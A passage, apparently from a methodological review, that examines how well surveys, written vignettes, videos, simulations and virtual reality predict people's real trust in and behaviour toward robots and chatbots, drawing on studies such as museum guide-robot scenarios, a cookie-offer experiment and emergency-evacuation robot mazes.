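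People are also bad at predicting how they will feel. FeldmanHall and colleagues relate their results to the "hot–cold empathy gap", the difficulty of predicting, while calm, what one will do under strong emotion. Asking people to predict what others will do does not avoid the problem. When FeldmanHall and colleagues described the shock experiment to 88 people, 74% predicted that participants would protect the other volunteer more if the choice were real, but participants protected the volunteer less. For trust in an emergency, the direction of this error is unclear. A fire alarm might make visitors grateful for any guide, or it might send them back to the door they came in by.

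People who want to look good bias their answers in a predictable direction when everyone knows which answer is respectable, as with ethnic discrimination. With machines, respondents may disagree about what looks good. An engineering student may want to seem at ease with robots, while a nurse may want to seem careful. Overreliance is probably an exception, and surveys are likely to underestimate it, because few guards would tell a researcher that they would stop watching the monitors. Screening out respondents who care most about appearances may not solve this. Among the German employers, even those least inclined to give socially desirable answers showed no significant discrimination in the survey. The survey was also wrong about university dropouts, even though employers can legitimately prefer or reject them.

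A written description draws attention to whatever it mentions. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that a direct question about price can make people more conscious of price than they would be in a shop. Similarly, a reader who learns that a robot explains its route has little else to judge it by, whereas a visitor in a noisy corridor may not listen to the explanation. Vignettes are therefore likely to exaggerate the effects of the features they describe, both positive and negative. Whether they overstate or understate the overall level of trust depends on whether they mention mostly strengths or mostly faults. Careless reading shrinks the effects of the features. The two errors can cancel out, so an effect of plausible size does not show that a vignette is free of them.

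Habit and circumstances may matter more than attitudes once people have to act. A guard who has watched monitors for ten years may keep watching them however much they trust the patrol robot. This generally weakens the relationship between what individuals say and what they do, and it can also make average behavior differ from the average answer. People will probably rely on a system less than they say if using it takes work, as donating data did, and more than they say if using it is easy but checking it takes work.

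### Remedies from economics

Economists have tried to reduce hypothetical bias by changing what they tell respondents or how they treat the answers. Four common methods are:

- **Cheap talk:** a script warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to avoid this.
- **Consequentiality:** the researcher tells respondents that their answers may influence a real decision, such as whether a project goes ahead.
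- **Certainty ratings:** respondents say how sure they are, and the researcher may then count an unsure "yes" as a "no".
- **Honesty priming:** respondents first do a small task that brings honesty to mind.

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that cheap talk, consequentiality and certainty ratings all significantly reduced the bias.

Results from individual studies are less consistent. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes a food-purchase study by De-Magistris and colleagues (2013) in which cheap talk did not reduce the bias. After honesty priming, however, hypothetical values no longer differed significantly from real ones. In a driving study by Beck and colleagues (2016), adjusting answers for certainty in the wrong way could make the bias worse, but a model that estimated choices and certainty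 together reduced it. None of these methods is reliable in a new setting without a check against real behaviour.

A more direct solution is to give the answers real consequences. In one procedure that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, participants state the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the participant must buy the product at the drawn price; otherwise they cannot buy it. A participant who overstates might have to pay more than the product is worth to them, and one who understates might miss a good price, so the best strategy is to tell the truth.

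In another version, people make many choices and researchers carry out one of them, picked at random. A trust study could ask participants which of an AI system's recommendations they would accept without checking, then pay them according to the result of one picked at random. Both procedures need a product that people can receive, which is a problem for researchers whose robot does not exist yet, but a study of AI advice needs only the recommendations and the correct answers.

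Cheap talk and counting an unsure "yes" as a "no" are both meant to correct overstatement, which makes them particularly risky in research on trust, where people may understate instead. People who only imagined the ice-cream robot accepted it less than the café's customers did, and a cheap-talk warning not to exaggerate would probably have widened that gap.

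## Replacing a live robot with video, simulation or virtual reality

If a museum doubts that a written vignette is informative enough, it could show people a video of its guide robot leading somebody down a corridor, have them explore a simulated corridor with a keyboard, or give them a virtual reality headset. These methods avoid bringing 200 people to a real robot, but each leaves out part of what a visitor would experience.

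### Three differences from a live robot

A study may simulate the robot, show it on a screen instead of in the room, or have participants watch someone else interact with it.

| Medium | Real robot? | In the room? | Does the participant take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watching someone else with a live robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live video link to a robot | Yes | No | Yes |
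| Recorded video of a robot | Yes | No | No |
| Interactive simulation | No | No | Yes |
| Recorded video of a simulation | No | No | No |

Recorded video removes both the robot's physical presence and the participant's interaction with it, so a study that compares video with live interaction can't show which change caused a difference in ratings. Researchers can isolate the effect of physical presence by comparing a robot in the same room as the participant with the same robot on a live video link, through which it can still respond.

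Virtual reality does not have its own row because researchers use the term for different things. Some show a computer-generated robot in a headset, and others show a three-dimensional film of a real robot. In both cases, the robot appears to be in the same space as the participant but is not physically present.

### Taking part and watching

Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, compared four groups of 40 people. One group interacted with a real wheeled robot in a university laboratory while wearing chest cameras. Another steered an avatar through a simulated copy of the laboratory in a web browser. The other two groups watched recordings of these sessions. Each viewer saw one participant's session, so the robot performed no better or worse in the video groups than in the interactive ones.

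There were two tasks. In the "following" task, the robot led the participant around obstacles along a set route. In the "art" task, the participant and the robot investigated a supposed art theft. The robot led the participant to a picture, displayed an instruction to count certain objects in it, moved away while the participant counted, and then came back to lead them to the next picture.

Watching had opposite effects on competence ratings in the two tasks. In the following task, people who watched the real robot on video rated its competence at 5.05 out of 7, while those who had followed it gave it 4.65. In the art task, people who took part rated the robot more competent than viewers did, at 5.56 against 5.20, averaged over the real and simulated versions. In their earlier research, which used only a following task, Tsoi and colleagues had also found that video viewers rated the robot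 more competent. They suggest that the art task may have given a different result because it was more complex. Perhaps a robot's hesitations bother the person waiting behind it more than they bother a viewer, whereas in the art task the participant also notices the robot responding to them. The study did not test this explanation.

The paper calls these effects small or very small, and reports the art-task difference as 0.18 standard deviations. Its own test result implies about twice that:

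d = 2√(F ÷ df) = 2√(5.39 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.37

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, F is the test statistic and df is its degrees of freedom. The published averages and standard errors give the same result. A similar calculation puts the difference in the following task at about 0.44, not the reported 0.22. Both corrected differences are modest but large enough to matter to somebody choosing between two robots.

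The reversal is less certain. Tsoi and colleagues ran about 40 tests on the ratings, and eight were significant at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance alone. The result for the following task was only just significant. The groups also contained different kinds of people, because those who met the real robot answered flyers or heard about the study by word of mouth, while the other three groups signed up through an online platform.

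None of the scales measured trust. The competence scale comes closest, since performance trust is largely a belief that the robot can do its job, but a visitor may consider a robot competent and still not follow it.

### Real and simulated robots

People thought the simulated robot was better than the real one at understanding others. Tsoi and colleagues asked whether the robot could, for example, work out what people think or respond appropriately to their emotions. The table shows these ratings for the following task, beside the competence ratings for the art task. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published averages, which is possible because the groups were of equal size.

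| Group | Competence, art task (out of 7) | Social intelligence, following task (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Took part with the real robot | 5.59 | 2.11 |
| Watched the real robot on video | 5.29* | 2.35* |
| Took part in the simulation | 5.53* | 2.60 |
| Watched the simulation on video | 5.11 | 2.53 |

Tsoi and colleagues recommend interactive simulation over video because its results seem closer to those of live interaction. The competence ratings support this, but on social intelligence the video of the real robot was the closest of the three substitutes to the live robot, and the interactive simulation was the furthest. The better substitute therefore depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

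Some of the gap in social intelligence may also come from recruitment differences. The simulated robot scored 0.49 points higher than the real one between the two groups that took part, but only 0.18 higher between the two groups that watched, who were all online participants. Tsoi and colleagues suggest another explanation: the avatars behaved much more simply than people do, which may have affected how well the robot seemed to understand them.

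Simulation had the opposite effect in an experiment on empathy. Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, had people play Sudoku with a small humanoid robot that chatted with them. The robot began to stutter and jerk, then said it had a computer virus and was afraid of losing its memory if repaired. A researcher came in, looking bored, and reset it. The robot then introduced itself as if it had never met the participant.

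Participants rated how strongly they felt 24 emotions, giving a total between 24 and 120. Those who had played with the physical robot averaged 66, compared with 55 for an animated copy on a screen and 56 for a copy shown on a live video image of the participant's own table. A separate group that played with the physical robot without any illness or reset also averaged 55, so on this measure people felt no more for a simulated robot that lost its memory than for a real one to which nothing had happened. The groups had only 12 to 14 people each, and the simulated robots looked smaller and made no motor noise. Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of using an animation to study whether a rescue worker would abandon a robot in a disaster zone, an example that Seo and colleagues raise.

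The simulated robots in the Sudoku study were also on a screen, so the study could not separate the effect of simulation from the effect of the screen. Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, tried to separate these effects in two experiments. In the first, 32 people moved coloured blocks at the request of a robot, an animated copy of the robot and a person. Participants could see only the eyes of each, through a slot. They found the robot more credible, informative and enjoyable than the animation, but not significantly more reliable or fair.

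In the second experiment, 82 people either sat across a table from a robot or saw it on a television by live link from the next room. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of eight scales, including trustworthiness and reliability. Kidd and Breazeal concluded that it matters whether the robot really exists, but not whether it is in the room.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Everyone in the first experiment judged all three characters, which makes small differences easier to detect. The analysis also appears to have treated thousands of ratings from 32 people as largely independent, which makes significant results more likely. The second experiment used separate groups of about 41 people and could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so presence might have had as large an effect as reality without reaching significance. Neither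 experiment compared an animated robot with a real one on television, which would have tested the conclusion directly.

### Physical presence and behaviour

People may treat a robot differently when it is in the room rather than on a screen, even if they rate it much the same. Tsoi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) in which people moved books for a robot that was either in the room or on a live video link. Participants readily cooperated in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was physically present. They also kept further away from the robot when it was in the room. The difference remained when another group saw a second camera view from above, which supplied the depth that a flat screen lacks.

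The robot was real and responsive in both settings, so its physical presence is the most likely cause of the difference. The experiment treated obedience to the odd request as a sign of trust, but strictly it measured compliance, and some participants may have obeyed because it is harder to refuse a robot standing in front of them. For the guide robot, the direction of the effect may matter more than its cause. An on-screen study might correctly show that people follow the robot towards a marked exit but underestimate how many would follow it through an unmarked door, and so underestimate overreliance.

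Li's (2015) review of 33 experiments, *The benefit of being physically present*, also found that robots were more persuasive, and people perceived them more positively, in the room than on a screen, whether the screen showed video of the same robot or a virtual character. People performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports a similar benefit from an experiment with 100 people solving puzzles. The experiment compared personalised advice from a robot in the room, from the same robot on video and from its voice alone.

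Li's review is limited as evidence about video because it tallied the direction of each effect, which does not show how large the benefit is. Few of the experiments isolated presence. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, note that only four of the experiments Li reviewed compared people's impressions of a humanoid robot in the room with impressions of it on video. They also describe a later overview of 65 experiments, six of which compared a live robot with video of the same robot, with inconclusive results. In some experiments the robot on screen did better.

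### When "no difference" is not equivalence

Mara and colleagues ran their own comparison at a technology museum in Austria. Visitors watched a four-and-a-half-minute scene in which Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot, talked to an actor about his calendar and searched the web for him. One group watched the scene live. The others saw a recording on an ordinary screen, on a 3D screen or in a virtual reality headset. A hidden technician controlled the robot so that every live performance followed the same script. Nobody in any group took part in the scene, so the effect of the robot's presence is not mixed with the effect of participation.

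The medium affected immediacy, the feeling of being there in the scene. On a seven-point scale, immediacy averaged 4.88 live, 4.48 in virtual reality, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 on the ordinary screen. But the 119 people in the analysis did not differ significantly by medium in how eerie or likeable they found the robot, or in whether they would buy one. Mara and colleagues think it reasonable for now to assume that the medium makes no substantial difference to such responses. They also warn against generalising from one experiment and say the study could have missed small effects.

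It could also have missed fairly large ones. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level is roughly:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)

With 30 people per group, this gives 0.72 standard deviations, or 0.74 after a correction for small samples. If ratings of the robot varied as much as ratings of immediacy did, that would be almost a point on the seven-point scale. The study had less than a one in three chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations between two media, the size of the difference in Tsoi and colleagues' art task. To have an 80% chance, it would have needed about 115 people in each group.

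Immediacy was 0.40 points lower with the headset than in the live scene. The difference was not significant, and Mara and colleagues suggest that virtual reality might therefore be a reasonable substitute in similar studies. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the data are compatible both with virtual reality matching the live scene and with it falling a full point short. The headset group also rated the robot as significantly less humanlike than the live group did (2.91 against 3.53).

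In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) compared trust in a robot across three settings, with only ten people in each. A wheeled robot guided each person around five paintings in a mock gallery, which was either physical, a virtual reality copy, or a copy on a monitor that people moved through with a gamepad. The trust questionnaire asked what percentage of the time the robot had various trustworthy qualities. The average was 84% in the physical gallery, 79% in virtual reality and 82% on the monitor, and the differences were not statistically significant.

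With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points. It would probably have missed a gap like the almost 12-point difference in acceptance between people who imagined the ice-cream robot and people it had served. Plomin and colleagues calculated that the test had 15.5% power. Answers to different items on the trust scale were also only loosely related (a reliability of 0.64, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), so Plomin and colleagues set the scale aside in their discussion. The experiment therefore offers almost no evidence about whether stated trust transfers.

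Its behavioural results are more informative. The software recorded how far people stayed from the robot, and Plomin and colleagues took a shorter distance to mean more trust. On the way to the first painting, people followed the robot at an average distance of 0.74 metres in the real gallery, 0.98 in virtual reality and 1.98 on the monitor. At the first painting, the monitor group stood 87 centimetres further away than the real-gallery group. By the fifth painting, the gap was 12 centimetres.

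The monitor group probably moved closer to the robot over the five paintings because they were mastering the controls and the view, rather than because they were coming to trust it. Six of the group's ten members had never used a gamepad, and two people said they stood back to fit the robot and the painting on the screen together. Distance is a doubtful measure of trust in any medium. The people who moved books for a robot in the room kept further away from it than those who saw it on video, yet they were more willing to carry out its unusual request. Plomin and colleagues note that other researchers interpret greater distance as respect.

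An equivalence test would better support a claim that two media agree. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, and can claim agreement only if the data rule out anything larger.

### The same preferences in different people

As with the driving simulators, group results can match across media even when individuals' results do not. Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, showed 15 people both a live and a video version of a scene. In the live version, each person sat in an armchair while a robot brought them a television remote control from the front, left or right. In the video, they watched the robot approach an actor, partly from the actor's point of view. Half saw the live version first.

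In both the live and video versions, most people liked the frontal approach least, although the researchers had expected them to prefer it because they could see the robot throughout. Fourteen people named a favourite direction in both versions. Their totals, reconstructed from the published percentages, were the same live and on video, with seven preferring the right, six the left and one the front.

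Yet six of the 14 had changed their minds. Two had switched from left to right and two from right to left, one from front to left and one from left to front, so the changes cancelled out. Woods and colleagues' statistical test found no significant difference, but it only detects switches that go more one way than the other, so it would have given the same result if all 14 had switched in balanced pairs.

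Agreement on the least popular direction was higher, at 85%, but about 74% would be expected by chance because so many people disliked the frontal approach in both versions. Agreement was 87% on whether the robot's speed was right, and 60% to 80% on whether it stopped at the right distance, depending on the direction.

These figures don't show that video caused the disagreements. Many people had no strong preference between left and right, and some might have changed their answers even between two live sessions. A second live session would have shown how often that happens. A manufacturer could use the video to rule out the frontal approach as a default, but a robot that adapted to each owner would need to ask the owner again at home.

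A larger study by the same group supports using video for defaults. In *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, Walters, Lohse and colleagues had 42 people judge live and recorded approaches while sitting at a table, sitting in the open, standing in the open or standing against a wall. In both media, people disliked a frontal approach when they were seated or had their backs to a wall, but accepted it when they stood in the open. The video reproduced how preferences changed with the situation, which is harder than reproducing one overall favourite.

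### Choosing a medium for the question

Recorded video works well for studying how a robot looks or moves, if the robot's behaviour does not depend much on the viewer. The museum could use it to test whether people prefer the guide robot to wait beside a door or in front of it. Walters and colleagues expect video to become less suitable as interaction increases. They recommend opening a video with a wide shot that shows where everyone is, then mixing the user's point of view with views from outside, and showing the action in real time. They avoid shots from the robot's point of view so that viewers identify with the person.

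If the robot exists, filming it is usually better than animating it. Tsoi and colleagues' participants found the simulated versions more mentally demanding than the real ones (3.15 against 2.45 out of 7) and more frustrating (2.21 against 1.68). That frustration could affect what people say about the robot. Filming does not fully solve the problem, since people who watched the real robot on video reported more effort (3.05) than people who met it (1.98).

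Researchers need an interactive simulation to study how people respond when a robot reacts to them. For example, the museum can't use a recording to find out whether visitors wait for a robot that turns round to check on them. Simulation also suits a robot still in development, such as the drawing robot. Participants need enough practice with the controls first, or their early behaviour will reflect their skill with a gamepad. Researchers should also recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Tsoi and colleagues had to leave out 35 participants from their interactive groups because of incomplete recordings or surveys.

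The case for replacing a live robot with virtual reality is strongest where distance and bodily movement matter. At each of the five paintings in the mock gallery, participants' average distance from the robot in virtual reality was within about 11 centimetres of the average in the real gallery, though the groups were too small to establish a close match. Virtual reality can also put people in an emergency evacuation without exposing them to a fire. However, most researchers still have to bring participants to a headset, which removes much of the saving in time and money that makes online studies attractive.

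A live video link is mainly useful for studying presence itself, or robots that people will use from a distance. For example, a guard who supervises a patrol robot from a control room will see it only on a screen, so video is a more realistic setting for studying that guard than a robot in the room.

The museum needs a live robot to find out how many visitors will obey an unexpected instruction, or how they will behave close to a machine that could knock them over. But it does not need to test every design live. Woods and colleagues recommend video as a pilot for live trials, and the museum could use it to narrow ten designs to two. It should then test both live, because testing only the higher-ranked one would not show whether the video had ranked them correctly.

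## Using written descriptions in place of interaction

Written descriptions are even quicker and cheaper to produce than videos. The museum could write a paragraph about each of its ten possible guide robots in an afternoon. But readers can't see or hear the robot, so they have to imagine whatever the paragraph leaves out.

### What readers have to imagine

The sentence "A robot offers to lead you to the exit" leaves out the robot's size, its speed, how well it can navigate the building and whether its manner is brisk or apologetic. Readers fill these gaps differently, which makes their ratings noisier. Suppose trust ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points among people who all see the same robot, and differences between imagined robots independently add a standard deviation of 20. Readers' ratings will then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25. If a spoken explanation adds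 10 points of trust in both groups, the effect is 0.67 standard deviations among people who see the robot but only 0.40 among readers. A study therefore needs (25 ÷ 15)² ≈ 2.8 times as many readers to detect it. Researchers can often afford this because online participants are cheap.

Written descriptions create two other problems that larger samples do not solve. People who like machines may picture a better robot, in which case a correlation between enthusiasm and trust partly reflects what they pictured. A phrase may also change more about the imagined robot than the researcher intended. If one version of the vignette mentions that the robot explains its route, readers may infer that it is more advanced and makes fewer wrong turns. Researchers would then credit the explanation with trust that came from the imagined accuracy. They can reduce this risk by stating the important facts in every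 version, such as the robot's height, speed and number of wrong turns in the last 50 fire drills. They can also ask readers afterwards what they pictured.

### Text, video and live robots with older adults

*Effect of scenario media on elder adults' evaluation of human-robot interaction* (Xu, Ng and colleagues, 2013) compared older adults' responses to social robots presented through text, video or live interaction, with similar scenario content. Several aspects of acceptance changed with the medium. Two later experiments by the same group added interactive video, and the medium again affected acceptance and attitudes.

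*Too good to be true* summarises this research and reports that live interaction was better on several measures, but text and video gave fairly good results for general attitudes towards robots. That makes sense, because people already have general attitudes before they read a description, and the description adds little. Their opinion of one particular machine depends much more on what they can see it do.

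Wong, Tan and colleagues (2012) report in *Effect of scenario media on human-robot interaction evaluation* that participants also pointed out more design problems and proposed more redesigns when the medium had higher fidelity. Readers can't notice that a robot's voice is too quiet or that its arm comes too close if the text mentions neither. A robot may therefore do well in a text vignette partly because readers have imagined one that works. The museum would probably learn more about what is wrong with its guide robot from a dozen people who had met it than from 200 who had read about it.

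### The same offer in writing and in person

*Too good to be true* also reports an experiment on "phantom costs", the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. The experiment made the same offer in a written vignette and in person. In the online version, 466 Americans read that a person or a robot had started talking to them on a walk and offered them a leftover cookie. In half of the vignettes, the person or robot also offered to pay them two dollars to eat it. A photograph showed either a young man or Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, holding the cookies.

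The live version took place in university buildings in New Zealand, where the same man or robot called out the same offer to passers-by. A researcher sitting nearby secretly controlled the robot. The analysis included 224 passers-by, none of whom had known it was a study. The table shows how many people accepted, calculated from the published statistical model's coefficients.

| Offer | Read about it | Received it live |
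|---|---|---|
| Cookie from a person | 26% | 65% |
| Cookie and $2 from a person | 12% | 24% |
| Cookie from a robot | 53% | 61% |
| Cookie and $2 from a robot | 40% | 30% |

Offering money made people less likely to accept in every case, so the direction of the effect transferred, but its size may not have. Money reduced acceptance by 13 or 14 percentage points among readers, but by 31 points for the live robot and 41 for the live person. The paper reports no significant difference between the written and live versions (p = 0.14), but because of how the model was coded, this test covers only offers made by a person. Combining the results for the person and the robot gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the vignette probably understated the effect.

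The vignette was much more misleading about whether people would rather accept a cookie from a robot or a person. Readers favoured the robot by about 27 points. When the offer was made live, the robot did 4 points worse than the person without the money and 6 points better with it, and neither difference was significant. The gap between robot and person differed significantly between the written and live versions (p = 0.005).

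People's explanations suggest why. Of the 235 who read about the person, 126 mentioned not taking food from strangers, compared with five of the 108 who met him. Despite the photograph, many readers seem to have thought of the strangers they were warned about as children, while the passers-by met a smiling young man in their own university. The passers-by were also more likely to mention being hungry or not hungry: 41 of 224 did, compared with only five of the 466 readers. A vignette about a guide robot may similarly leave out whether the visitor is tired, late or already lost.

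However, the two samples also differed in age, since the readers averaged 38 and the passers-by were nearly all students. A stranger giving away cookies is also less alarming on a campus than on a walk. The difference in acceptance rates is itself unreliable, because earlier experiments by Vonasch and colleagues, which used only human offers, found the reverse. In those experiments, 55% accepted a plain cookie online and 39% in person, and money reduced acceptance by roughly 20 points both online and in person.

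Live participants could also do things that the vignette did not allow. Twelve took the cookie but refused the coin. Some people touched the robot or helped themselves before it spoke to them. One man came back several times a day to greet it, although the experimenter had told him it was not autonomous.

### A chatbot's name and typing indicator

Vignette studies of chatbots typically show people screenshots of a conversation and ask how human the chatbot seems. In *Vignettes or Bots*, Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues (2026) compared this method with live chat in an experiment with three factors, each with two versions. Cues such as a human name and a typing indicator made the chatbot seem significantly more human in the vignettes but had no detectable effect on people who chatted with it.

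The likely explanation is that a cue counts for more in a short description, which offers little other evidence, than in a conversation. Someone chatting with a chatbot notices its name, but also whether its replies make sense, how quickly they arrive and whether it remembers what was said. If people roughly average the evidence, the effect of each cue shrinks as the evidence accumulates. Suppose that the name "Emma" scores 8 points higher for humanness than "Assistant 4". The name would raise the average by 8 ÷ 4 = 2 points if it were one of four equally important pieces of evidence, but by only 0.4 points if it were one of 20, an effect most studies would miss.

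Dilution probably applies best to superficial cues. In the cookie experiment, the two-dollar offer seems to have had a larger effect in person, perhaps because it gave people a reason to doubt the other party's motives as they decided whether to eat the cookie. Compared with a vignette, a real emergency may reduce the effect of a robot's name and increase the effect of an odd instruction from it.

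Finding a significant effect in one medium but not in the other does not by itself show that the effects differ. Suppose that a name raises perceived humanness by 0.50 points in vignettes and 0.30 in live chat, each with a standard error of 0.20. The first effect is significant, at 2.5 times its standard error, and the second is not, at 1.5 times. But the difference between them is 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28, which is almost no evidence that the medium changes the effect. The right test is for an interaction between medium and cue, as in the cookie experiment. Schuetzler and colleagues fairly describe their own results as initial evidence.

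### Attitudes before and after meeting a robot

Reviews suggest that meeting a robot changes how people feel about robots in general. The full review by Naneva and colleagues covered 97 studies with over 13,000 participants. Sarda Gou, one of its two lead authors, reports in a doctoral thesis that attitudes were slightly positive overall and that the type of exposure (direct, indirect or none) was the main factor affecting them. An earlier review of 42 studies about robots as workers found that attitudes were more positive where people had met actual robots.

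These comparisons are between studies, so the studies differ in more than whether people had contact with a robot. People who have no contact may be answering questions about robots in general, while those who have just met Nao are thinking of a small robot with big eyes. Researchers can describe any robot, but they can only have people meet robots that work and are reasonably safe. The kind of job matters too, and 69% of the studies of robots as workers concerned health and social services. People who choose to meet a robot may also differ from those who don't.

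Questioning the same people before and after they meet a robot avoids differences between groups. Sobolewska, Vanderschantz and Bitcon (2021) did this in *He's adorable and I want to take him home* with nine adults who had never met a social robot. Each spent about three minutes with Nao, which introduced itself, asked some yes-or-no questions and made an animal noise. The median trust score rose from 41.67 to 49.58. Ratings of how alive the robot seemed rose from 2.5 to 4 out of 5 and likeability from 3 to 5, but perceived intelligence and safety stayed at 4.

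The interviews are more informative than the scores. Participants were surprised at how much Nao moved and disappointed by its conversation, which was scripted and often made them repeat themselves. A description that leaves out both movement and speech could therefore lead readers to underestimate how much a robot moves and overestimate how well it talks, and the overall trust rating would not reveal either error.

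The study had nine participants, five of them postgraduate computing students, so the size of the increase means little. No comparison group answered the questionnaire twice without meeting Nao, so some of the change could come from repeating the questionnaire or wanting to please the researcher. A larger study could randomly assign some people to meet the robot and others to read about it between the two questionnaires.

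Contact does not always improve ratings either. In Frederiksen's wiring repair study, people who worked with real hardware trusted the system less than the online group did and felt less social presence, the sense of being with somebody (4.09 against 5.55). How the contact goes also matters. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021), 15 people carried a table with an autonomous robot. The eight who had no problems gave it an average trust rating of 4.16, and the seven who had at least one failure gave it 3.07 (p = 0.04). Participants caused these failures themselves, for example by steering too close to an obstacle, so the second group may have been less confident from the start.

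Attitudes based on direct experience may also predict later behaviour better than attitudes based on indirect experience. Bender and colleagues cite the social psychologists Fazio and Zanna, who reached this conclusion in 1981. One reason is that attitudes formed through direct experience tend to be more extreme and less ambivalent. A visitor who has only read about the guide robot may have mixed feelings, so something as small as a crowd going the other way could decide whether they follow it. A visitor who has already followed it around the museum is more likely to have a settled opinion to act on.

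If this holds for trust in robots, two groups could give the same average rating but differ in how well their ratings predict what each person does. A short live demonstration before the questionnaire could improve individual predictions even if it left the average unchanged. However, the demonstration has to resemble the later situation. People's experience of a robot on a quiet afternoon tour of the galleries may be a poor guide to what they will do in a smoke-filled corridor.

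### Moral judgements about robots

Some vignette studies have readers judge whether a robot acted rightly rather than whether they would trust it. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice one for the good of many?*, gave people written dilemmas in which a robot or a human could sacrifice one person to save several. Readers more strongly expected the robot than the human to make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

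Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* reports on a University of Helsinki project in which participants read short stories about a similar dilemma and saw pictures of the decision-maker: a human, a traditional-looking robot or one of two humanoid robots. They considered the same decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when the human or the traditional-looking robot did.

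These studies provide evidence about blame and about norms, meaning what people think a robot ought to do. Reading is a fairly natural way to form such judgements. Most people who blame a company for a robot accident will have read about it in the news, and jurors also judge events from descriptions. A vignette still simplifies, because it presents as certain what a real witness would dispute, but its readers are in a similar position to the people the researcher wants to understand.

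Trust puts people in a different position because they have to depend on the robot themselves. Someone might think that a rescue robot should save five strangers instead of one, yet refuse to be alone with it for fear of being the one. A person who finds a humanoid robot's decision distasteful may still follow it to the exit because it has a map. Moral vignettes are more relevant to whether people think a robot means well than to whether they think it is competent, and neither belief determines what people will do. A person's answers to written dilemmas may also predict their own behaviour poorly, as with the Belgian students who faced a choice about shocking mice.

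### Describing systems that do not exist

When nobody has built a system, vignettes may be the only available source of evidence about it. *Beyond Companionship* (2025) reports interviews with six people about a hypothetical petlike robot that older adults could use to communicate with family and friends. Five of the six were men, and all were interested in technology. The paper argues that anticipated use can reveal people's values and expectations but does not predict whether they will adopt the robot, how they will learn to use it or what will happen when it breaks down. It treats the participants' comments about touch as "design hypotheses" and recommends establishing that the robot is usable before testing its effects in larger studies.

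That is a sensible standard for trust research too. A vignette can show that people worry about who programmed a robot, or that they would never let it lock a door behind them, before engineers spend a year building the lock. Expectations also affect what people do. Visitors will decide whether to approach the museum's robot based on a sign, a news story or a friend's account. A written description is therefore a realistic way to study that first decision, but it becomes less realistic once visitors have spent a minute with the robot.

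A vignette can be interactive. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), a study of how people recognise bias, embedded vignette-like scenarios in a dialogue with an AI system to make them more realistic. A trust study could similarly let participants question a simulated guide robot about its route before they decide whether to follow it.

The difficulty of building a chatbot is no longer much of a reason to use vignettes instead. Schuetzler, Grimshaw and Giboney pointed out in 2024 that vignettes had been attractive because even a simple working chatbot took extensive work to develop, and that large language models had cut that work from months to hours. A researcher who wants to know whether a human name makes people trust a chatbot can now give half of the participants a working chatbot called Emma and the other half the same chatbot without a name.

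## How people treat a robot that has failed, on screen and in the room

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner studied whether people would follow a robot that had already led them the wrong way, as they might have to in a fire. They used an online maze, a simulated office and a real building with artificial smoke. On screen, many people abandoned the robot after a single mistake. In the building, all 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half of them had just watched it make a mistake.

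### Two rounds in an online maze

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online participants to find the exit of a simulated maze that resembled an office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. One robot went straight to the exit in 30 seconds or less. Another wandered and took about 90 seconds, and a third went to a corner with no exit and stopped. Each robot performed the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know this when they made their second choice.

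Robinette and colleagues tried other failures in pilot studies, such as a robot that drove in loops and one that searched everywhere except near the exit. They dropped these because people took too long to realise that anything was wrong. Some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The published results therefore describe how people react to a failure they can easily recognise, and the pilots suggest that people will follow a robot for a long time when the failure is harder to recognise.

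The maze came in two versions. In the first, participants could earn a $1 bonus by getting out within 30 seconds, and the bonus then shrank to nothing over the next minute. In the second, they had to imagine an emergency in which their character survived only if they found the exit before a 60-second countdown ended. Both versions began with examples of how other people had done. People with a good robot typically earned the whole bonus or survived, and people with a bad one typically got nothing or died. Those who went alone earned about 50 cents or survived about half the time.

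In the bonus version, 85% of participants accepted the robot's help before they had seen it guide anyone, compared with 70% in the survival version. The main analysis covers only the participants who accepted, 90 in each version. Of each 90, 30 had followed the efficient robot in the first round and 60 had followed one of the two that failed.

After a failure, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points in both versions, but whether they chose it again depended on the version. In the bonus version, 42 of the 60 people whose robot had failed chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 whose robot had been efficient, a difference of 13 points that was not statistically significant. In the survival version, the figures were 30 of 60 and 29 of 30, a difference of 47 points. Stated trust matched the second choice more closely in the survival version (φ = 0.745,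 where 1 is a perfect match) than in the bonus version (φ = 0.422).

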